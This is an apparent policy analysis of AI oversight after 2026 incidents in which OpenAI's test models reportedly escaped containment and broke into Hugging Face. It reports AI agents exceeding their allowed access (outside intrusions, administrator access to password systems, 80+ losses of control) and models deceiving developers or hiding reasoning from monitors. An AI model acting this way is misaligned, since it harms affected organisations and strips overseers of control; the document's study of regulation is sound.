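In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for information about the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

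OpenAI then disclosed the incident publicly, although SB 53 did not require it to. The Act's reporting duty covers only a "critical safety incident", and the copy in AGORA defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that leads to death or injury;
- harm on the scale of the Act's definition of a catastrophe;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
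- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

The break-in injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused anything like $1 billion of damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. KQED interprets that clause's exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. The wording is less clear, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. Even if the exception does not apply, the state would have to show both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer first judges whether an incident qualifies.

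The legislature had foreseen the danger and included the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use among the ten topics that a company's framework must cover. But it required companies only to describe how they would manage that risk, and to report an escape only if it led to injury or came close to catastrophe. Because the list of reportable events was precise, developers knew in advance what they had to disclose, but within seven months a serious event occurred that was not on the list.

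Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards. KQED points out that other developers may have had escapes they did not disclose. Companies' reports under SB 53 are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he considered it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's first bill and did not support SB 53 until Governor Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

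### Why California sued under older laws

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its cover page, neither of them SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers or disturbs a whole community.

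The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it ran such tests under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. The state also says OpenAI broke its own internal policies. This resembles a claim under SB 53, but the state uses it to argue that the company's public assurances were misleading.

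The complaint describes a much larger problem than one break-in. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases from the complaint, including incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation and at RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers. In another case, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords.

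OpenAI replied that California's suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the case yet.

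SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for this case. It bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its framework, and it exempts statements made in good faith. To prove a breach of the framework, the state would have to show that OpenAI failed to provide containment it had promised in its framework. A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful practices, but neither of the state's two grounds depends on such a breach.

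The older laws also let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which may matter more than the fines. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. That would total $200,000 per defendant if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, and far more if it counted one for every person the company misled.

A broad ban on dishonest business could therefore cover conduct that a detailed AI law written the year before had left out, as broad duties did in the payment protection insurance cases. But, like those cases, the suit came after the harm.

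The state also had trouble getting information. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and according to the complaint, the company sent little beyond public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is accurate, the regulator had the power to overrule the company but relied mostly on what the company chose to tell it.

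### Europe's first requests for information

The AI Office had been holding technical compliance dialogues with developers since 2025 and planned to rely on them first. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

The Office soon moved beyond dialogue. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had entered three outside organisations during tests, both voluntarily gave it documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office judged these insufficient and used its new powers to send formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their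 models.

By November the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A supervisor would need these facts before it could disagree with a company. The Commission had at least decided that the companies' own selection of documents was not enough.

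On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation would raise the question of whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' break-ins happened during tests. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the break-ins. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

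The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though lawmakers were thinking of deliberate trials, not of a model escaping from a closed test. It may also be possible to argue that the exemption does not cover both models, because OpenAI described only one of the two it named as pre-release, and the exemption is harder to apply to a model that customers can already use. If the lawyers are right, Europe's broad duty to reduce systemic risk has much the same gap as California's list of incidents. The gap would come from the scope of the law, so the Commission could not close it by interpreting the duty flexibly.

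The AI Office's capacity is also uncertain. When the Commission created the Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. Their work includes promoting European AI and helping to carry out the rest of the Act, so far fewer must be able to question a frontier developer's test results. In November, several campaign groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power itself.

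### The American federal government

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the federal government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis in Lawfare, an American legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

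Officials used export-control law to overrule a developer and take its products off the market for 19 days, which is almost the opposite of self-regulation. It is not principles-based oversight either, because that law was not written to set safety standards for models. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

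Officials who act without published criteria are hard to hold to account. Developers cannot know what to change, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government is acting on safety or on something else. But the episode shows that a government with suitable powers can make a frontier developer withdraw a model quickly. The AI Office has a similar power under the AI Act, but by early December it had only asked questions.

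### A threshold that aged

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations was meant to identify the most advanced models. In December 2026, less than a year after the threshold took effect, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

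Anthropic could remain covered as a company while many of its models were not. One model above the threshold, even an unfinished one, is enough to bring its developer under the Act. But the duties themselves concern "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold:

- The framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models.
- The developer must publish a safety report when it releases a new frontier model.
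- The summaries of risk from internal use that it sends to the state concern frontier models.
- It must report critical incidents that involve frontier models, and for any others the Act merely encourages a report.

A company may apply its framework to smaller models anyway, but the law does not oblige it to.

The Act complicates this by counting the operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning or other modification. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 3 × 10^25 to refine the model. The total of 9 × 10^25 leaves the model outside the law, but another 2 × 10^25 of refinement would bring it in, even if the model hardly improved.

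Suppose the company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses it to generate training data for a smaller model trained with 4 × 10^25. The Act does not clearly count the larger model's operations towards the smaller one's total, so the smaller model could fall outside the law despite being nearly as capable. Kaplan may also have counted operations differently from the Act, so his statement is not enough to determine whether the Act covers any particular model.

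If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter each year, and a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train one year, an equally capable model will take 7.5 × 10^25 the next. The later model would fall outside the law despite being just as dangerous. An outdated threshold is worse than an outdated minimum standard because it exempts such a model from every requirement, while the old standard still binds every firm at its original level.

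Outsiders also can't easily tell which models have fallen outside SB 53. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high, so anyone relying on them could have thought that the law covered models it did not. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate models below it, so the Act probably still covers most of the models that SB 53 no longer does.

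California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definition by 1 January 2027. The Act directs the department to favour definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. A company can easily apply a computing threshold in advance because it plans its training beforehand, but Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that outsiders would struggle to verify it. A threshold based on what a model can do would follow the danger more closely, but nobody can apply it with confidence until the model exists.

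## How could oversight keep pace with fast-improving models?

California's SB 53 precisely defined a computing threshold and a list of reportable incidents, and within a year both had missed important cases. A broad duty would have lasted longer but given companies more room to interpret it in their own favour. Proposals for future oversight range from leaving SB 53 much as it is to letting a government stop a company from training a model.

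### Waiting for evidence

Dean Ball, a policy writer who defends SB 53, wants the law to leave safety methods to the companies because officials cannot yet tell which are best. A legislature that picked one would probably keep it long after the companies had found something better. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank that Ball advised on before joining OpenAI, describes the dilemma behind this approach. Acting early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The companies, which have much of the expertise, design and disclose their own practices, and public bodies check their claims.

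A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that Ball co-wrote anticipated the problem with the threshold. It argued that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing used to train it, may quickly go out of date. It proposed that the law instead regulate the large companies that build the models, as it already does with banks and insurers. SB 53 does this only partly, because it uses revenue to decide which companies face the main duties but attaches most of those duties to models above the threshold.

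The weak point is checking, since SB 53 gives California no right to test a model. Companies also choose their own tests, terms and schedules, so officials cannot easily compare results across companies, which weakens a law meant to produce evidence. But a standard reporting form would be consistent with Ball's argument, since a state can prescribe what companies disclose without prescribing how they make models safe. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

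### Auditing what companies promise

Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring developers to hire auditors, who will check whether each company follows its own framework. A company could pass such an audit by promising little. Suppose Company A promises that outside experts will spend 200 hours trying to get a new model to help with a biological weapon, while Company B promises to "consider appropriate testing". A's experts stop after 190 hours and the auditor reports a breach, while B runs tests for an afternoon and gets a clean report. Anyone comparing the two reports would trust B more, even though A tested for much longer, and A would learn to promise less.

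Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, and the best earned only about a third of the marks, yet all of those companies could have passed an audit of this kind. An auditor could also grade the framework itself against a common list of criteria and publish the grade with the verdict. That would not set a minimum standard, but readers could see how strong the company's framework was.

Even a narrow audit requires an honest auditor, and there is good evidence on how to get one. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment there, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from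 a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's ability to deceive. But under Illinois's law the developer will choose and pay the auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

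### Principles first, rules later

Judging whether a company's framework is strict enough requires a standard that the company did not write. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that the law start with a broad duty, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, while regulators and independent experts closely monitor how companies interpret it. Rules would gradually replace the principles as everyone learns what works.

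They choose the level of detail separately for each requirement, using two sets of questions. One set limits how specific the requirement should be:

- How well do experts understand the risk?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How closely do the companies' interests match the public's?

The other set helps to decide whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the detail:

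- Who has the expertise and the information?
- How often will the requirement change, and how hard is it for each body to change it?
- Whose incentives fit the purpose of the law?
- Can the body that delegates the job oversee the work and take it back?

Officials would struggle to write a good protocol for the duty to test models for dangerous abilities, because the risks are changing and no settled method exists. A tester has to draw out everything the model can do by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training. A model that fails a hacking test when asked plainly may pass it with the right software. The best technique also differs from one model to the next, and a company's own staff usually know most about which techniques work on its models.

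Schuett and colleagues conclude that legislation, regulation and standards should all stay fairly abstract on testing for now. A suitable requirement might name the kinds of ability to test for, involve independent outsiders and make the results count in the decision to release, but a full protocol would go too far. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which experts wrote a year later, comes close to this approach.

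This approach assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, that developers' interests differ from the public's, and that regulators have limited expertise. That combination is worrying, given that the FSA relied on principles, trusted managers and had too few people to question RBS. Building up regulators' capacity is one of the three main recommendations, but the other two depend on it. If skilled supervisors arrive three years after the broad duty takes effect, companies will have spent that time deciding what it means.

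History is a limited guide to moving from principles to rules. American nuclear regulation started with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues also point out that, unlike AI regulators, nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology.

They propose much more intrusive supervision than the FSA practised. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Regulators could correct practices that fall short, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. They accept that stricter rules might be better if the assumptions turn out to be wrong, perhaps including a limit on the computing used for training.

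The principles may never become specific rules, since companies may prefer the freedom and officials may be busy. A legislature could set a deadline for the regulator to either replace each broad duty with a rule or explain publicly why it cannot.

### Private regulators that compete

Governments could also pay somebody else to develop the expertise, or make the companies pay. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a market in regulation. Gillian Hadfield was then advising OpenAI on policy, and Jack Clark is a founder of Anthropic. Their system would work as follows:

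1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators design ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for licences.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write requirements, monitor the company and fine it.
4. The government checks the results and can suspend or withdraw a licence.

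Private regulators would profit from inventing better methods of oversight, and they could pay engineers far more than a government does. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot risky driving before it caused a crash.

A company that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. TRUSTe gained business by giving its seal to websites that a stricter certifier might have refused. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because all of them would have to achieve the same outcomes to keep their licences. Each would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheated. And the government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

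This protection works only where the government can measure outcomes. Suppose the government allows each AI model a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. One private regulator meets that limit, while a cheaper one lets the risk rise to one in 100. If each oversees ten models for five years, the strict regulator has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 60 per cent chance. More likely than not, the government will see two clean records, and companies will move to the cheaper regulator. Car accidents are common enough to reveal the difference, because officials will notice if a lax regulator's fleet has 80 accidents when 50 are normal.

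Hadfield and Clark also accept that an industry with only two or three companies would have too few customers to support several competing regulators. They offer the idea as one tool among several. It looks much more useful for overseeing AI in banking or cars than for overseeing the handful of companies that build the most capable models. They warn that governments may fail to watch the private regulators, and cite the credit rating agencies before 2008, which had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight.

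### An industry body with a supervisor

A single compulsory body would stop companies from shopping around for an overseer. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. According to Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Tabassi and Duffy thought this form could be reasonable but that choosing it "was never the hard part".

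Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, works out the harder parts:

- **Membership.** Every developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The government supervisor, not the body, would update that threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.
- **Board.** Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. Developers would elect the industry members together, so that no company owned a seat.
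- **Rules.** The supervisor would have to approve each one. It could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's answer was inadequate.
- **Enforcement.** Staff would audit companies from the choice of training data onwards, and models would have to pass safety tests even if the developer used them only internally.
- **Money.** A levy on companies that supply computing power would pay for the staff.

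*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an earlier outline of the same idea, gave every member company a seat on the board. Thomas now thinks this might be necessary at first but would make it easier for one company to push for rules that hurt its rivals.

The finance industry has tried this, with mixed results. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, and so the dealers' profit, at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor ran the market and was supposed to police the dealers. In 1996 the SEC, which supervised it, censured it for failing to do so and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. Christie and Schultz found the problem in trading data, but outsiders have no comparable data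 on what AI developers do inside their laboratories.

The model by DeMarzo and colleagues predicts that such a body will be only as strict as it must be to keep the government away. Thomas recognises this, so the supervisor could write its own rules and punish companies directly. But companies might not believe the threat. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that American agencies have lost so much legal power that industry self-regulation with federal backing will become more likely. That loss of power would also make the federal backing less of a threat. Thomas adds that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the party in power.

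Thomas replies that the board would supply the independence that agencies have lost, and that members would want it to investigate their rivals. That may work for rules that affect companies differently, but it is less convincing when all of them would benefit from a lower standard, as the Nasdaq dealers did. The Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government, describes a version in which accredited evaluators would do the testing and a federal agency would still make the final decision on anything that could stop a release.

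### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have that power over training as well as release. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", Amodei wrote in November 2026. A single careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the plan:

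1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
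4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. A much more capable new model, for example, could not help to build later models until a waiting period had passed.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days, but could drop that practice at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a complete halt to development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

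David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge should be taken seriously, because big companies have often favoured rules that their smaller rivals could not afford. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion and 10 per cent for one with $500 million. A limit on the whole industry's speed could also protect the leaders by making it harder for others to catch up. Amodei also wants strong export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs, and both would hold back Chinese competitors.

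Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. The government could halt its training runs, and the waiting period would restrict whichever company had just built a much stronger model, which is often Anthropic. Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture depends on who would write the thresholds, choose the evaluators and decide what risk is unacceptable. If the companies did, Sacks would have a point. A public body could reduce the burden on small companies by paying for the tests.

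Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he dismisses much of the current fear as "a panic". Europe's stricter product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under liability, courts don't need a list of dangerous abilities in advance, and the threat of damages applies to a new model from the day of its release. But a victim has to prove harm first, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Liability therefore works better as an addition to testing than as a substitute for it.

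### Who waits for whom

All these designs face the problem Amodei describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI improves faster than policy responds. He writes that four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading developers.

The European Commission took between 19 and 28 months to issue each of its first three fines under the Digital Services Act. A company that releases a major model every four months would release five to seven in that time. An auditor who reports once a year would assess some models after their successors had replaced them. Faster officials would help, but it matters more whether the company must wait for the regulator's decision. Requiring it to wait would shift the burden of delay to the company from the public, which would otherwise be exposed to the risk while the regulator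 decides.

Amodei's waiting period would give outside testers time to examine a model before the company uses it to build the next one. If testing took 60 days and there were no wait, the company could use the model this way for two months before anyone outside knew whether it was safe.

Officials may still miss the deadline, so the law has to specify what happens then. If a missed deadline means approval, models that an understaffed office can't review in time are approved automatically, and the company is once again the only judge of its own model. If it means refusal, a staff shortage holds up the company, which gives it a reason to support the office's budget. But an office that can block a model by doing nothing can also abuse that power. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which fairly describes the risk after the Commerce Department's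 use of export controls in June.

The trigger for the wait is also hard to define. The wait would last a precise number of days, but it would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could split one large advance into four smaller ones and argue that none was significant. A regulator could respond by measuring progress from the last model that had completed the wait, but it would then need a reliable measure of capability.

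### What the tests can show

All of these proposals eventually need someone to find out what a model can do and how it behaves, which has become harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI system can read it for signs of deception. This check fails if a model can do the dangerous part of its thinking without writing it down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

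Fast improvement in models weakens both rules and principles. A rule requiring companies to monitor their models' reasoning would be easy to check, but a company could comply fully while its monitor caught fewer problems with each new model. A principle requiring adequate monitoring would stay relevant, but the regulator would have trouble showing that a company's monitoring was inadequate.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when the test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has such an ability. If the test detects the ability seven times out of ten when it is present, and never raises a false alarm, a clean result cuts the chance to about 7 per cent. If the test detects it only four times out of ten, a clean result leaves a chance of about 13 per cent. A regulator that saw only the clean result in the company's report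 could not tell these cases apart, even though the remaining risk is nearly twice as high in the second.

Tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. If a tester gets a model to break into a protected network, that is enough to show that it can. A law can therefore attach firm consequences to a demonstrated dangerous ability, but has to be more careful about treating a failure to find one as proof of safety. A published pass mark, such as xAI's on the MASK test, creates another difficulty, because a company can train its model for the test.

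### Who would do the testing

Good testers are scarce and expensive. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. At that rate, a hundred engineers, fewer than the EU planned for its whole AI Office, would cost $100 million a year.

Low public pay threatens supervisors' independence as well as their skill. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* favours giving supervisors wide discretion but warns that the risk of capture is especially high when companies can offer them much higher salaries. A supervisor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to block its model. A ban on moving straight from supervising developers to working for them would help, but it would also put off some of the best candidates.

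This is the strongest practical argument for an industry body or a private regulator, since either could pay market wages. A government could get some of this benefit by collecting a levy and exempting a small testing office from the normal pay scale. A 0.1 per cent levy on $100 billion of computing would cover the hundred engineers. Thomas replies that Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination of freedoms but has repeatedly given it to industry bodies. That is a good reason to expect the United States to choose an industry body, but it doesn't show that one would be stricter.

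AI could do some of the oversight. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to build machine-learning tools that check companies automatically. For the most capable models, though, the best tools may come from the companies under inspection, and a regulator would need a way to check those tools too.

### What a law could fix now

The measurement problem affects some duties less than others. Schuett and colleagues judged in 2024 that reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because the kinds of information a government needs are fairly clear and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. A legislature could also write several other duties precisely, such as who sees what and who must agree to a change, because they don't depend on measuring how safe a model is.

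| Subject | What a rule could fix now | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A developer reports within 72 hours whenever its model enters an outside system without permission, even if nobody suffers harm | Which incidents deserve an investigation |
| Access | Outside evaluators can examine every frontier model, including those in internal use, and read unredacted records | Which tests to run |
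| Revisions | The framework in force when training begins applies until release, and weaker terms need a regulator's consent | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| Audits | The state assigns the auditor and pays from a common fund | What counts as good practice |
| Waiting period | A new model waits a fixed number of days before it helps to build another | Which models are capable enough to need the wait |
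| Dangerous abilities | Work stops if a test demonstrates a listed ability and the listed safeguards are missing | How to show that a model lacks the ability |

The reporting rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It might produce many reports, perhaps more than 80 from OpenAI's tests alone, but an office that could not read that many could not supervise the company. An agency should be able to add to the list of incidents that must be reported, because the next serious one may again be a kind lawmakers did not expect.

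If a company cut its promised testing from 100 hours to 20 just before a launch, SB 53 would leave the dispute open. A rule on revisions would settle it by requiring the company to finish the 100 hours or get permission. If the company objected that a better method had made the old promise pointless, the regulator could let it add the new method at once but require it to keep the old one until an evaluator agreed that the replacement was at least as strict. The duplicated work would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

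Access comes before the other duties in practice. An evaluator inside a company can see which tests the company ran and dropped, whether staff raised objections, and how the company uses a model the public doesn't know about. None of this requires reading a model's reasoning, so it stays useful as models become harder to monitor. Evaluators can still grow too close to the people they work with, so a public body should be able to rotate them.

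Nobody can yet write a precise rule for how much risk is acceptable, how to prove that a model will not escape human control, or which safeguards are good enough for a model that does not exist yet. On these questions, a law can require the developer to make its case, before it goes ahead, to people who have seen the evidence and can refuse permission. The law cannot specify in advance what would convince them until there are better tests.
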